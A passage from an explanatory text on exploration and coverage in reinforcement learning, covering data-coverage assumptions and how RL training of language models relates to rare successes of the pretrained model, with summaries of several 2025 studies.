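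Another option is to assume only that the data cover the policies that matter. As with the fixed datasets for games, a policy's mismatch with the data is the largest ratio between a pair's share of the policy's time and its share of the data. Halgryn and colleagues assume a limit on this kind of mismatch for every policy that arises during learning, which they call "all-policy" coverage. They note that Zhan and colleagues (2022) needed this limit for only one policy when learning from fixed data.

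The difference can be enormous. Suppose the records for the twenty-choice lock come from an operator who enters the full combination on one attempt in ten and gets the first choice wrong on the others. Each correct pair makes up one thirtieth of the data. A policy that always opens the lock spends one twenty-first of its time on each of these pairs, so its mismatch is only 1.4. The data contain no mistakes at the tenth choice, so the mismatch for a policy that makes one there is infinite. A learner can still copy the good policy from these records, as long as it doesn't trust high estimates for actions missing from them, but it isn't guaranteed to find a better policy that the operator never tried.

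### Language models

Developers train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The state is the problem and the text written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). Every action makes the text longer, so the model never returns to an earlier state within an answer. Moving to another problem when the answer ends acts as a reset.

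Coverage is easy to guarantee in theory, but some answers are too rare to appear in practice. A language model chooses tokens with a softmax, so every token has positive probability. If training kept returning to the same problems and these probabilities stayed above a fixed positive minimum, every possible answer would come up infinitely often. Even so, an answer of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, would come up about once in $10^{46}$ attempts.

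Many different texts reach the right answer, so the model doesn't have to produce a particular one. The pretrained model takes the place of the exploring policy. If it answers correctly with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average.

A common training method samples a group of answers to the same problem and raises the probability of the better ones. If every answer fails, the model learns nothing from the group. If each answer succeeds with probability $p$, groups of sixteen contain at least one success 15% of the time when $p=0.01$, but only about once in 60,000 groups when $p$ is one in a million.

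Many training methods also penalize the model for moving away from its pretrained version. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the penalty has weight $w$, the best achievable probability of success is

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/w}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/w}}.$$

With $w=0.1$, this is 99.6% for $p=0.01$ and 2.2% for $p=10^{-6}$. The penalty therefore limits how far training can raise the probability of a very rare success, even if the model samples it.

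In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can find solutions that the pretrained model almost never produces. They gave trained models and their pretrained versions many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models solved more problems with many attempts, often hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

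Liu, Diao and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles, and periodically replaced the reference version in the penalty with a more recent one. This lets the model move further from its starting point than a fixed reference would. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weakest, and on some mathematics tasks the model could solve a narrower range of problems after training.

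Wu, Xuan and colleagues found both effects in *The Invisible Leash*. Training added some correct answers that the original model practically never gave, but it usually lost more than it added. All these experiments used mostly small open models, so they do not settle what much longer training can do with larger ones.

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still have a small chance of success. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, on average, has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If it attempts the same problem 1,600 times during training, it will probably succeed at least once, and training can then make that success more common. Some apparently new abilities may therefore come from successes that were too rare to show up in the test.

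Training can also build up in stages to a solution that the pretrained model would almost never find. Suppose a problem needs two skills, and the model applies each correctly 1% of the time, independently of the other. It then solves the problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems first raises the success rate of each skill to 90%, the model solves the harder problem 81% of the time. The pretrained model therefore only needs to apply each skill correctly some of the time, provided that the training problems reward the skills separately.
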